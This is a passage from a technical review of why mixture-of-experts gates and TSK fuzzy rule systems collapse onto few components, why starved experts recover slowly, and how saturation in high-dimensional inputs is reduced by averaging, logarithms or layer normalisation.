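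The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ are positive. For two components, Li, Du and colleagues prove that if the first starts with more than half the activation, by however small a margin, and is at least as competent as the second, its activation $p_1$ tends to 1. The competence gap grows at the rate $\alpha(2p_1-1)$, which is positive from the start, so the first component's advantage in loss keeps increasing. This raises $p_1$, which makes the competence gap grow faster. The logarithm of $p_1/p_2$ rises at least as fast as a constant times the square of time.

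The result is stronger than Kiselev's because its assumptions are stronger. Nothing in the model makes the scores decay, and competence grows without limit, which eventually drives the losses below any value, including zero.

| | Two-step example | Kiselev | Li, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises a component's score | Its output would reduce the error | The gate selects it | Its loss is below average |
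| What limits the lead | The error vanishes | Scores decay | Nothing |
| When a small lead grows | While error remains | If $a>2\gamma T$ | Always, without a competence deficit |
| End state | 0.546 and 0.454 | Lopsided, but not total | One component takes all |

The model's equation for the activations also differs from gradient descent. Gradient descent on the separate loss moves each score at a rate proportional to $p_r(\bar\ell-\ell_r)$, whereas the model's equation in effect omits the factor $p_r$. With two components, collapse still occurs when this factor is restored, but much more slowly, because the losing component's activation then shrinks with time $t$ roughly as $1/t^2$ instead of exponentially in $t^2$.

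In the model used by Li, Du and colleagues, one of several components takes everything if its competence advantage over each rival, added up over time, grows without limit. The loop can stop if the components approach the same level of competence quickly enough, because the accumulated advantage then stays finite and so does the ratio of their activations. Much the same happened in the two-step example, where the pressure on the gate disappeared before one side could win.

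### Collapse in translation mixtures

An earlier experiment shows the loop in full-sized networks. In *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation* (2019), Shen, Ott and colleagues trained mixtures of three English-to-German translation components, hoping each would learn a different style. They weighted each component's gradient by its *responsibility*, its gate weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the correct translation, rescaled so that responsibilities sum to 1. A component that already translated slightly better therefore received more of the training.

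The mixtures tended to collapse when each component had its own decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, and the responsibilities were updated after every batch. One component then translated well, while the others scored almost zero on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Sharing one decoder among the components helped, as updates to a popular component also trained the rest. Keeping separate decoders but recomputing the responsibilities only once per pass through the data also worked, probably because an early lead could not grow with each batch.

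Combining the two changes could cause the opposite failure, in which no component specialises. With a shared decoder, infrequent updates and responsibilities split among the three components, the components produced nearly identical translations. Shen and colleagues suspect that long training on the initial random responsibilities kept them from diverging.

### A proof of specialisation

The same instability can be useful, because components that all do the same work can specialise only if small initial differences between them grow. Kiselev cites a 1996 analysis by Kang and Oh, who found that a classical mixture trained on few examples stays in a symmetric state, but that beyond a critical amount of data the symmetry breaks and the gate divides up the inputs. Rastegar's *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a simplified calculation with two experts and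 normally distributed inputs. If the experts already differ slightly, a balanced gate is unstable in the direction of the boundary that correctly separates the inputs, so growth away from balance leads to a useful division of labour.

Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that training can reach such a division. They constructed inputs from several clusters, where each input contains a part that identifies its cluster, a part that carries the label in a form specific to that cluster, and a part that carries a misleading signal from a different cluster. If the true and misleading signals are equally strong on average, no single two-layer convolutional network of the type they studied can exceed 87.5% accuracy. A top-1 mixture of these networks with a cubic non-linearity reaches nearly 100%. Each expert becomes accurate on one cluster, and the gate learns to send each input to a suitable expert.

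The proof depends on the experts becoming different before the gate begins to discriminate between inputs. The gate starts with all scores at zero, and random noise added to the scores spreads the inputs almost evenly across the experts. The experts' outputs are tiny at first, which keeps the gate's gradient small. Meanwhile, each expert learns the label signal that its random initial weights matched best.

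The proof also removes half of the loop, because Chen and colleagues divide each expert's gradient by its own length before every update. This keeps a small activation or load from shrinking the step, so an expert with little traffic learns as fast as one with a lot. The gate still uses its ordinary gradient, so small differences between the scores of equally good experts keep growing. The proof has no bound on these differences over unlimited training, so training must stop early for the result to hold. Chen and colleagues believed that a load-balancing penalty would make early stopping unnecessary, but they did not prove it.

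The remaining half of the loop can still leave experts with no inputs. In one of their runs, eight experts each started with about 2,000 of 16,000 inputs, drawn from four clusters. By the end, four experts had about 4,000 inputs each, all from a single cluster, and the other four had none. Winner-take-all competition had occurred within each cluster, but the mixture had specialised perfectly, and test accuracy was 100%.

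Linear experts gave a very different result at a similar level of concentration. In one run, three of the eight experts received 94% of the inputs, but each handled a mixture of clusters, and accuracy was 90.6%. This gate used the equivalent of 3 experts by the sum-of-squares measure, while the specialised gate used the equivalent of 4. A load-balancing penalty raised the linear mixtures' average accuracy in this setting only from 93.0% to 93.8%, so uneven use was not their main problem. The non-linear mixtures averaged 99.5% without a penalty.

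### What decides the outcome

The gate's gradient may explain which of the two outcomes occurs. Suppose half the inputs have $x=1$ and half have $x=-1$, and a linear gate starts with equal scores. As in the two-step example, the target is 1, and on each input one component outputs 0.2 and the other outputs 0.

If the first component gives the better output on both kinds of input, the gradients for the slope $\beta$ cancel and only the constants $\alpha$ change. After one step of size 1, the first component's activation is 0.522 on both kinds of input, which is the start of a collapse. If instead the first component is better when $x=1$ and the second is better when $x=-1$, only the slopes change. The first component's activation becomes 0.522 on one kind of input and 0.478 on the other, so its average remains exactly 0.5. If the slopes keep changing in the same direction, the components specialise.

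Randomly initialised components will usually have some of both kinds of lead. Several conditions determine which grows faster:

- **The data.** Inputs that fall into groups needing different treatment give different components room to lead. Chen and colleagues found that mixtures of four experts did not improve on a single network at ordinary image classification, but raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 network from 88.2% to 92.6% on a task they had designed to contain clusters. These runs also used a small balancing penalty.
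- **The capacity of each component.** If one component can fit all the data, there is little error left to reward a second. If it cannot, the remaining error favours any component that does better on the difficult inputs, provided that component still has enough activation to learn.
- **The timing.** A gate that moves before the components differ in what they do well can lock in a lead that owes more to chance than to skill. If the initial outputs in the two-step example were 0.02 and 0, the first step would raise the leader's activation only to 0.502, which leaves more time for the components to diverge.
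- **Any outside bias.** A constant preference for one component acts on every input, so it pushes towards collapse.

Kiselev tested the last condition in a trained model with two linear experts and a target that followed a different line on each side of zero. With little or no bias, the gate used both experts and placed its boundary near zero. A strong enough bias sent all inputs to one expert, and the error rose. Positive feedback was always present, but the benefit of dividing the inputs outweighed a moderate bias. With hard top-1 routing and no penalty, the load shifted almost entirely to one expert much more readily.

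None of these studies trained a fuzzy system. Clustering with *k*-means places the initial centres in different parts of the data, so each rule should begin with an advantage on its own inputs, which ought to favour specialisation. Cui and colleagues observed concentration despite this start. This could be partly because successful rules widen, which extends their advantage from nearby inputs to distant ones, but the plots do not separate this effect from others.

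## Why a starved component rarely recovers

Suppose a component's activation has fallen to 0.01, and the data then change so that it would do better than the leading component. The gate's gradient now acts to raise its activation, but the activation hardly moves. Xu and colleagues calculate how long the recovery takes.

### A small activation slows its own return

Write $u_r=\partial L/\partial p_r$ for the rate at which the loss rises when component $r$ gets more weight, so that a lower value is better. Training cannot change the activations directly. It changes the scores, and the Jacobian matrix $J$ of the softmax gives the effect of each score on each activation:

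$$J_{rj}=\frac{\partial p_r}{\partial s_j}=p_r\left([\,r=j\,]-p_j\right).$$

Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, moves the scores by $\dot s=-Ju$. The activations then move by $\dot p=J\dot s$, so

$$\dot p=-J^2u.$$

The Jacobian enters once when the gradient passes back through the softmax to the scores, and again when the new scores pass forward to the activations. Every entry in a component's row contains its own activation as a factor. For two components, let $p$ be the activation of the one that the loss now favours and $A$ its advantage, the difference between the two values of $u$. The equation becomes

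$$\dot p=2p^2(1-p)^2A.$$

With $A=1$, the activation rises at a rate of 0.125 when $p=0.5$, but only about 0.0002 when $p=0.01$. If the advantage stays at 1, the time to climb from $\varepsilon$ to one half is

$$T=\int_\varepsilon^{1/2}\frac{dp}{2p^2(1-p)^2}=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}-\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}+\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Starting activation | Time, Jacobian applied twice | Time, Jacobian applied once |
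|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 |

The first step, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes nearly half of the 54 time units. The last column is for the flow $\dot p=p(1-p)A$, in which the advantage moves the scores directly. Li, Du and colleagues assume such a flow, so in their model a starved component stays starved only because its rival keeps improving.

The double-Jacobian equation is symmetric, so a component with a constant disadvantage of 1 also needs 54 time units to fall from one half to 0.01. In the earlier example with frozen outputs, the leader took about 330 steps to reach 0.99 with an advantage of 0.16 to 0.18, and the other component would need about as long to undo this with an equal advantage. In practice, recovery is likely to be harder than the fall, because the starved component's own parameters also learn in proportion to its activation. Its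 advantage has to come from what it already does well, a change in the data or a decline in the leader. Kiselev's model also has hysteresis, a separate effect in which a starved expert needs a stronger push as well as more time.

### When recovery is faster

With more than two components, a starved one can also rise because others fall. Let $x$ be its activation and $w_k=p_k/(1-x)$ the share of the remaining activation that component $k$ holds. Xu and colleagues show that

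$$\dot x=x(1-x)^2\Big[\Lambda+x\Big(1+\sum_k w_k^2\Big)A\Big],\qquad \Lambda=\sum_k w_k^2\,(u_k-\bar u).$$

Here $\bar u$ is the weighted average of $u$ over the other components, and $A$ is the starved component's advantage over that average. The covariance $\Lambda$ is positive when the components with the most weight tend to do the most harm. Their scores then fall, and the starved component gains part of the activation they lose, even if its own score barely changes.

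If $\Lambda$ stays above a fixed positive level throughout the recovery and outweighs the advantage term, $x$ grows at a rate roughly proportional to its size. Recovery time then increases only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. If $\Lambda$ is zero, as it always is with two components, and the advantage stays positive and bounded, recovery time is again proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose the starved component has an activation of 0.01 and two others split the rest 80 to 20. If $u$ is 1 for the larger and 0 for the smaller, $\Lambda$ is 0.096, and the starved component's activation grows by about 9% per unit of time without any advantage over the average. In the two-component case, an advantage of 1 gave only 2%. But if the larger component is the better one, $\Lambda$ is −0.096, and the starved component's activation rises only if its advantage exceeds 5.7. Training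 tends to produce the second case because it gives more weight to components that lower the loss. Logarithmic recovery therefore seems most likely after a sudden change that makes the dominant components perform badly.

Xu and colleagues checked both regimes by simulation, and the recovery times matched their formulas to within four parts in ten million. For the logarithmic case, they constructed gradients that held $\Lambda$ at 0.001. The agreement confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real training keeps the covariance positive long enough.

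### Long-lasting but not final

When the components are fixed, a starved component can be permanently excluded, not just slow to recover. Xu and colleagues give an example with three components that output the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a target of (0.35, −0.20). The mixture closest to the target gives them weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. From an equal start, the third component's activation had fallen to 0.0016 after 2,000 time units and was still falling toward zero.

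The result changes if the components learn. Xu and colleagues let each component's output move freely towards a single common target under squared-error loss, with a learning rate $\eta$ times the gate's. They prove that for every positive $\eta$, all activations converge to positive values. The error that drives the scores shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t/R}$, so the scores can move only a finite distance. The gate stalled for the same reason in the earlier two-step example.

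A positive activation can still be very small. In that example, the leader's final activation rises from about 0.55 to about 0.86 if the components learn ten times more slowly than the gate, and to 0.99 if a hundred times more slowly. The theorem's lower bound is much weaker, guaranteeing the loser an activation of only about $5\times10^{-32}$ in the tenfold case. Once the error is gone, no gradient remains to raise the loser's activation. Collapse in this model is never total, and a later change in the data can reverse it, but the model does not return to balance by itself.

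How far the weights concentrate on one component depends on the loss. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analysed the same combination of trainable outputs and softmax weights as a simplified model of attention in language models. With equal initial scores and logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy), the output that initially agrees best with the target always stays ahead, and its weight tends to 1. Because this loss never reaches zero, the total push on the scores grows without limit, though only with the logarithm of time. With squared error, the total push is finite and the concentration is only partial. The concentration was stronger in regression problems where the error shrank more slowly.

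Language models also train on cross-entropy, but several next words are usually possible, so the best prediction does not require infinitely large scores. When Varre and colleagues used a loss that compares the predicted distribution with a target distribution, the weights behaved more as they did under squared error. Language-model training may therefore fall between the two cases.

The assumption of one common target fails in almost any real task. The remaining error can then keep pushing the gate, as it did when the outputs were frozen. The theorem does not cover this case. But varied inputs can also help a starved component. Even if its average activation is tiny, it may receive substantial weight on a few inputs and keep learning from them. Because all inputs share the gate's parameters, this learning can raise the component's score on similar inputs.

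### Components that hard selection cuts off

The recovery formula also assumes that the gate gives every component some weight, but top-k routing gives weight only to the selected experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the gradients for a gate that rescales the selected weights to sum to 1. On a single token, the gradient is exactly zero for an unselected expert's score and parameters. If $k=1$, the selected expert's weight is always 1 after rescaling, so even its score gets no gradient from the task.

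Without rescaling, the unselected scores still appear in the softmax denominator and receive a small gradient. But *VER* (2025), a paper on a mixture-of-experts model for robot vision, points out that this gradient does not depend on the unselected experts' outputs. In the four-component example with activations of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, suppose only the first two components run, both outputs are positive and their weighted sum is too low. Even if the third component's output would have been exactly right, the gradient step lowers its score, because this raises the weights of the first two.

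*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to standard training leaving out the gradient term for changes in which components are selected. A change in the scores can alter both the selection and the weights within it, but the selection changes only in jumps, so ordinary back-propagation cannot use its derivative.

An expert excluded on one token can still learn from others. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) shows that each token sent to an expert changes the expert's input weights and the matching row of the gate along the same direction, that of the token's vector. Selection therefore improves the expert's fit to similar tokens and can also raise its score on them. An expert that receives no tokens gets neither benefit and can be selected again only through indirect changes, such as a fall in the selected experts' scores, a shift in the token vectors,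 added noise or a balancing penalty. There is no general formula for how long this takes.

A TSK system has no such cut-off, and its rules may recover faster than the recovery formula suggests, because a rule's centre and width affect its score more strongly when the input is far away. With one feature, widths of 1 and an input at the winner's centre, a rule with an activation of 0.01 is 3.03 widths from the input. A small gradient step on its centre and width moves its score about 94 times as far as the same gradient would move a free score, which nearly offsets one of the two factors of 0.01. At an activation of 0.001, the multiplier is only about 205, too small to offset a 1,000-fold slowdown. This calculation covers a single input, and the rule's consequent still learns in proportion to the rule's activation.

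### Recovery in a small language model

Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in a language model with six layers, eight experts per layer and top-2 routing. They trained it without a balancing penalty or router noise to predict the next token in AG News, a collection of news articles. After 29,950 steps, they suppressed one little-used expert in each of the four middle layers.

In one test, researchers lifted the suppression. Within 1,024 steps, the expert's mean activation had returned to at least 0.05 at two consecutive checks in 24 of 32 cases, and in 29 of 32 when the number of tokens each expert could accept was limited. No expert recovered while the suppression continued. Recovery was therefore common in this model, but the experts had trained for almost 30,000 steps before losing their traffic. An expert starved from the start, while the others' roles were still forming, would have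 learned much less that was useful to the model.

The main experiment examined what helps an expert return. After 1,024 steps of suppression, Xu and colleagues adjusted the expert's bias in the gate to set its mean activation at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04. They then continued training in two branches with the same initial parameters and batches. One branch trained normally. In the other, they replaced the gate's gradient contributions for the suppressed expert and its busiest rival with their average, which removed the contrast between the two. They did this only for the news category on which the suppressed expert was most active.

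| Starting activation | Recovered in normal training | Recovered with the contrast removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.02 | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 0.04 | 85.9% | 81.3% |

In 16 pairs of runs without a token limit, averaging the gradients raised the mean recovery time from 796 to 841 steps, counting unrecovered cases as 1,024 steps (the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 31 to 58). In eight pairs with a token limit, the mean rose from 811 to 870 steps (interval 40 to 81). A gradient that separates the starved expert from its rival on particular inputs therefore helps it return, but the effect is modest. Averaging can also change the gradients' overall size, so Xu and colleagues suggest a further test with a control that matches the size.

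The lower recovery rates from small activations do not confirm the double-Jacobian law. With two experts and a constant advantage, that law predicts that an activation will take about 34 times as long to reach 0.05 from 0.005 as from 0.04. With a single Jacobian, it would take 10 times as long. The experiment cannot distinguish these predictions because most runs from the lowest activations had not recovered when it ended. It also used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and so can offset part of the slowdown that plain gradient flow predicts.

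### Stuck layers in a video model

Sha (2026), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*, reports a sequence of failures in a much larger model, a pretrained video generator with about 5 billion parameters that Sha converted into a mixture of experts. Each of its 30 layers received two routed experts, both exact copies of the original feed-forward block, and a shared expert that started close to zero. Sha trained only the gates and shared experts, for 5,000 steps, with a balancing penalty throughout.

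With a linear gate, about 26 layers appeared to use both routed experts after 2,000 steps, but the two experts' outputs were almost identical. Sha treats this similarity as a failure of the gate, although it follows from using frozen copies. A gate with a hidden layer used both experts at first, then about a third of the layers came to rely on one. In layer 4, the neglected expert's share of tokens fell from 40.2% at step 2,000 to 26.8% at step 3,000 and 16.1% at step 5,000. In layers 1, 6, 10 and 16, as in layer 4, the share fell to two-thirds and then two-fifths of its value at step 2,000. A share counted from the start of training would fall this way if the expert received no tokens after step 2,000, so the cut-off may have been sudden and complete.

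Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.2 did not stop the decline. Sha attributes this to the penalty's gradient also passing through a saturated softmax, which fits the analysis by Xu and colleagues. Only a third gate, which also used the text instructions, produced any recoveries. The neglected expert's share rose from 0.11% to over 4% in layer 2, and from 8% to 18% in layer 28. Sha counts about nine layers that remained stuck, but this count is uncertain because the shares listed for six of them are identical to those given for the previous gate.

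The routed experts were frozen copies, so neither could become better than the other. The experiment therefore shows a gate settling on one of two equivalent experts, but gives little evidence about whether lack of training keeps an expert from being selected. In an accidental run where the shared expert started with the full pretrained weights, fewer than 10% of layers became stuck, which suggests that the shared expert affects whether layers get stuck.

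Sha also found that limited numerical precision can stop learning. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent values near 115 only in steps of 0.5, so adding an update of 0.0002 leaves the value unchanged. A starved component's small updates can be lost in the same way, even when their direction is right. Sha solved this by storing the trainable parameters in 32-bit precision and using the 16-bit format only to compute outputs.

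There is also some evidence that starved experts can recover under a balancing penalty. Zhang (2026), in *E = T·H/(O+B)*, trained a small image classifier with 16 experts, and the number of experts that each received less than 1% of the use fell from 12 after epoch 10 to 4 after epoch 80. Zhang attributes the recovery to the penalty, so the result does not show that starved experts recover without one.

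## How many input features make a single fuzzy rule win

One rule can dominate a fuzzy system before training begins. The gaps between rules' scores tend to grow with the number of features, and when the leading rule's gap is large, the softmax gives that rule an activation close to 1 and the rest activations close to 0. This effect, called *saturation*, happens on a single input and does not depend on feedback between the gate and the components.

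Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, blame saturation for the poor results of TSK systems on high-dimensional data. In their example, three rules with scores of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3 have activations of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. Multiplying the scores by 100, to −10, −50 and −30, changes the activations to 1, $4\times10^{-18}$ and $2\times10^{-9}$. The rules keep their order, but the highest score now exceeds the other two by 20 and 40 instead of 0.2 and 0.4.

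Numeric underflow, the rounding of tiny firing levels to zero, is a different problem with the same origin. In 32-bit arithmetic, a rule whose centre is one width away from the input on every feature underflows once there are about 208 features. Subtracting the largest score from every score fixes this but doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the gate stays saturated.

### How fast the gaps grow

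Suppose two rules have widths of 1 and centres at 0.5 and −0.5 on every feature, and which rule has the higher centre varies between features. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their contributions to the gap between the rules' log activations partly cancel. The typical gap (one standard deviation) is $\sqrt D$ for $D$ features. With 5 features, the gap is 2.2 and the leading rule has an activation of 0.90. With 100 features, the gap is 10 and the leading rule has an activation of 0.99995.

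The gap grows faster when all the features favour the same rule. This happens for an input at the first rule's centre, where the gap is $D/2$, or 50 with 100 features. Real data usually fall between these cases because features are correlated.

### Fewer rules fire as features are added

Cui, Wu and Xu measured the effect on artificial data with 5 to 2,000 features, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. The class labels were also random, so there was no pattern to learn. They drew the rules' initial widths from a normal distribution with mean $h$ and standard deviation 0.2, and counted a rule as fired if its activation exceeded $10^{-4}$. They counted the fired rules before training and after 30 epochs.

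With $h=1$, the number of rules fired per input fell rapidly as features were added. The number of features also limited how many rules could fire. Adding more rules to the system did not necessarily raise this limit, but larger widths did.

The threshold helps explain the ceiling. A rule passes it roughly when its score is within 9.2 of the highest score, because $e^{-9.2}$ is about $10^{-4}$. Suppose the scores on one input are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. On average, about 2.3 of 30 rules then pass, including the top one, and about 3.2 of 200. Most of the extra rules score far below the top, and the few that score highly also raise the score needed to pass.

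### One winner per input, or the same winners everywhere

A saturated gate can still use all its rules. Cui, Wu and Xu note that different inputs may fire different rules, as in case A of the earlier four-component example. The gate then divides the input space into regions with sharp borders, and each rule learns from the inputs in its own region.

On real data, they found something closer to case B, with saturation and collapse occurring together. They trained systems with 60 rules on Books, a set of 2,000 Amazon product reviews with 400 features each, and tracked the rules' average activations over ten runs. A few rules had high averages, while most barely contributed to the predictions, and training did not change this.

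Small differences in width could be part of the reason. If an input is about one width from a rule's centre on each of 400 features, the rule's score is about −200. Making the rule 1% wider raises the score by about 4, which multiplies its firing level by about 50 on almost every input. Random differences in the initial widths largely average out over 400 features, but on standardised features the remainder still shifts a rule's score by roughly 6 in either direction, so some rules start with an advantage across the whole data set. In a system with few features, the same relative differences would hardly matter.

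Collapse can also occur without saturation. If two of 60 rules each receive half the weight on every input, no single rule wins, but the other 58 receive none.

### Widening, averaging and taking logarithms

The simplest remedy is to make the rules wider. Multiplying every width by $h$ divides each $z_{r,d}$ by $h$ and therefore each score by $h^2$, so making the rules five times as wide makes the gaps between scores 25 times smaller. In the tests on random data, $h\geq5$ removed most of the saturation with fewer than 1,000 features. However, $h$ is difficult to choose because the best value depends on the data.

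Cui, Wu and Xu propose a method called HTSK, short for high-dimensional TSK, which replaces the sum over features with an average:

$$s'_r(x)=\frac{s_r(x)}{D}=-\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}z_{r,d}^2.$$

The firing level becomes the geometric mean of the memberships, the $D$-th root of their product. Dividing the scores by $D$ has the same effect as multiplying the widths by $\sqrt D$, because $h^2=D$. This factor is about 3 with 10 features and about 70 with 4,955. In the three-rule example, if the small scores came from one feature and the large ones from 100, HTSK would give 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33 in both cases.

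The two versions compute the same function but can train differently. The optimiser Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the parameter's size, so a step of 0.01 changes a width of 1 by 1% but a width of 70 by 0.014%.

LogTSK, which Cui, Wu and Xu take from earlier work on detecting driver fatigue, replaces the firing level $f_r$ with $-1/\log f_r$. The logarithm of $f_r$ is the score, so the activation becomes

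$$p_r(x)=\frac{1/\lvert s_r(x)\rvert}{\sum_j 1/\lvert s_j(x)\rvert}.$$

Multiplying all the scores by the same number no longer changes the activations, which are 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22 for the three rules with either set of scores. Each rule is weighted in inverse proportion to its squared distance from the input, so one rule can still get almost all the weight if the input is almost exactly at its centre.

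Averaging can overcorrect. Cui, Wu and Xu compare it to the scaling in Transformers, the networks behind most language models. But a Transformer divides a sum of $d_k$ terms by $\sqrt{d_k}$, while HTSK divides a sum of $D$ terms by $D$. The leading rule's activation in the two-rule example is as follows:

| Features | Sum, typical input | Average, typical input | Sum, input at a centre | Average, input at a centre |
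|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Dividing by $D$ keeps the gate steady when the features agree, but when they are independent, the gate drifts towards equal weights, as in case C. The model then approaches a single linear function, because an equal-weight average of linear rules is itself linear. LogTSK has a similar tendency, because the relative differences between an input's distances to the centres shrink as independent features are added.

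The number of fired rules doesn't show this. On the random data, almost every rule fired in HTSK, including all 200 in the largest system. But 200 equally weighted rules would each have an activation of 0.005, which is fifty times the firing threshold.

### Accuracy on fourteen data sets

Cui, Wu and Xu compared the methods on 14 classification data sets with 10 to 4,955 features. Every system had 30 rules, and the figures are average test accuracies over ten runs, in per cent. The plain systems differ only in their mean initial width. PCA-TSK first compresses the features by principal component analysis. TSK-BN-UR adds batch normalisation and uniform regularisation (UR), which penalises unequal average activation.

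| Method | All 14 data sets | Vowel (10 features) | Isolet (617) | Colon (2,000) | Gisette (4,955) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTSK | 87.78 | 88.32 | 93.42 | 94.74 | 95.92 |
| LogTSK | 87.50 | 85.42 | 93.91 | 94.21 | 96.18 |
| Plain TSK, width 5 | 86.79 | 87.58 | 91.90 | 85.79 | 95.38 |
| Plain TSK, width 1 | 84.73 | 87.91 | 86.94 | 84.74 | 95.80 |
| Plain TSK, width 10 | 84.41 | 55.49 | 94.12 | 84.21 | 96.62 |
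| TSK-BN-UR | 84.33 | 87.21 | 86.99 | 81.95 | 94.14 |
| Plain TSK, width 50 | 84.20 | 49.83 | 93.14 | 94.74 | 96.10 |
| PCA-TSK | 82.15 | 80.81 | 87.18 | 70.00 | 93.66 |

HTSK beat the plain system of width 1 on all 14 data sets, by 3 points on average. Its average lead over a well-chosen fixed width of 5 was only 1 point, and nearly two-thirds of that came from Colon. Colon has only 62 samples, with about 19 in each test set, so a single prediction changes the result by about 5 points. Without Colon, the lead was about 0.4 points. HTSK's main benefit is avoiding a bad width, such as 10 or 50 on Vowel.

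The gain also does not rise steadily with the number of features. HTSK outperformed width 1 by 6.5 points on Isolet but by only 0.1 on Gisette, which has eight times as many features. Saturation evidently did little harm on Gisette, perhaps because sharp regions suit that task or a single linear rule already does well.

Training also became steadier. On Books, Cui, Wu and Xu repeatedly took a long trial step along the gradient and recorded how much the loss varied. It varied far more for the plain system of width 1 than for HTSK, LogTSK or the wider plain systems. A saturated gate behaves almost like a switch. In the two-rule example with 400 features, the activation goes from 0.01 to 0.99 within the middle 2.3% of the line between the centres. Most inputs therefore have almost no influence on the gate, while a small move of a centre can abruptly reassign inputs near the border to the other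 rule.

They also found larger gradients for the centres and widths in the plain system than in HTSK. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the averaging in HTSK divides those gradients by 400 when the activations are equal.

### Why a penalty on average activation need not cure saturation

TSK-BN-UR did slightly worse on average than the plain system of width 1, and it did better on only 5 of the 14 data sets. Neither of its two additions acts directly on the score gaps. In the design by Cui, Wu and Huang, the gate computes the firing levels from the unmodified inputs, and batch normalisation rescales only the inputs to the consequents.

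A saturated gate can fully satisfy a penalty on average activation, as in case A. Such a penalty can discourage collapse, but it does not favor 30 rules that share each input over 30 rules with separate regions.

Saturation also weakens the penalty's own gradient. Let $P$ be any penalty that depends only on the average activations, and write $c_r=\partial P/\partial\bar p_r$. Its gradient for the score of rule $j$ on input $x_n$ is

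$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_j(x_n)}=\frac{1}{N}\,p_j(x_n)\Big(c_j-\sum_r p_r(x_n)\,c_r\Big).$$

The factor $p_j$ is close to zero for a losing rule, and the bracket is close to zero for the winner because the sum almost equals $c_j$. With activations of 1, $4\times10^{-18}$ and $2\times10^{-9}$, the penalty can hardly change any of the three scores, however unequal the averages are. Only inputs near a border between rules contribute much to its gradient. Widening the rules or averaging the scores first would let the penalty act on more inputs.

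### Layer normalisation and sparse gates in larger networks

Hostetter and Chi (2025) use much longer rules in *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*. Their networks learn to play the video game DOOM from images, with up to 256 rules and 1,600 conditions per rule. They plotted the activations of 256 randomly initialised rules for three game images. With summed scores, few rules fired noticeably. Averaging raised all the activations but made them nearly uniform, much as we would expect from the two-rule example for independent features.

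They add that having many rules also pushes activations towards zero, since the activations must sum to 1. This dilution is almost the opposite of one rule winning. If the leading rule's score is 5 above all the others, its activation is 0.84 among 30 rules but only 0.37 among 256.

Their remedy is layer normalisation, applied to the scores before the softmax:

$$s'_r=\kappa\,\frac{s_r-\bar s}{\operatorname{sd}(s)}+\beta.$$

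Here $\bar s$ and $\operatorname{sd}(s)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores across the rules for one input, and $\kappa$ and $\beta$ are learned in training. Subtracting the mean and adding $\beta$ leave the gaps between scores, and so the activations, unchanged. The rescaling matters because it sets the standard deviation of the scores to $\kappa$, whatever the number of features. With $\kappa=1$, the three-rule example gives 0.72, 0.06 and 0.21 for either set of scores. Among 256 rules with normally distributed scores, the highest-scoring rule would have an activation of about 0.04, ten times an equal share. The idea has a precedent in the fuzzy literature. The bibliography of *PyTSK* (2022), a software toolbox, lists a paper from the same year on layer normalisation for TSK regression.

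Layer normalisation should also make averaging redundant, because dividing every score by $D$ divides the standard deviation by $D$ as well. In the plots, the difference between summed and averaged scores mostly disappeared. The small difference that remained may come from the constant that software usually adds to the variance to avoid division by zero.

Hostetter and Chi also tried replacing the softmax with 1.5-entmax, which gives low-scoring rules an activation of exactly zero, so that a person reading a decision could ignore most of the rules. The activations can still saturate. With two rules, a score lead of 2 gives the winner all the activation, whereas a softmax would leave the other rule 0.12. A rule with zero activation gets no gradient from that input, as under top-k routing.

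The DOOM results do not show which method is best. An automated search chose the design for each of seven scenarios. The best trials used averaging in three scenarios, layer normalisation in three others, and neither in the seventh, which involved firing a rocket launcher at a stationary target. That was also the only scenario where the fuzzy network did significantly worse than an ordinary neural network, scoring 37.2 against 58.4. But the search varied many settings at once. On Hostetter and Chi's preferred importance measure, where the scores total about 1, the choice between sum and average never scored above 0.08, and layer normalisation never above 0.06. The best trials used 1.5-entmax in three scenarios, mostly easier ones.

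### Changing how conditions combine

Another option is to use the smallest membership degree, instead of the product, as the firing level, so that only the worst-matching feature counts. With Gaussian memberships and independent, normally distributed features, adding features then leaves the gaps between the rules' scores about the same size. However, each rule's antecedent learns from only one feature per input. *High-Dimensional Fuzzy Inference Systems* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one system based on the minimum and another that keeps the product but adapts the membership functions to the number of features. Both systems gave competitive results on 18 data sets with 1,024 to 120,450 features.

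*ADMTSK* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a membership function that never falls below $1/e$, or about 0.37:

$$\mu_{r,d}(x_d)=\exp\left(-1+e^{-z_{r,d}^2/2}\right).$$

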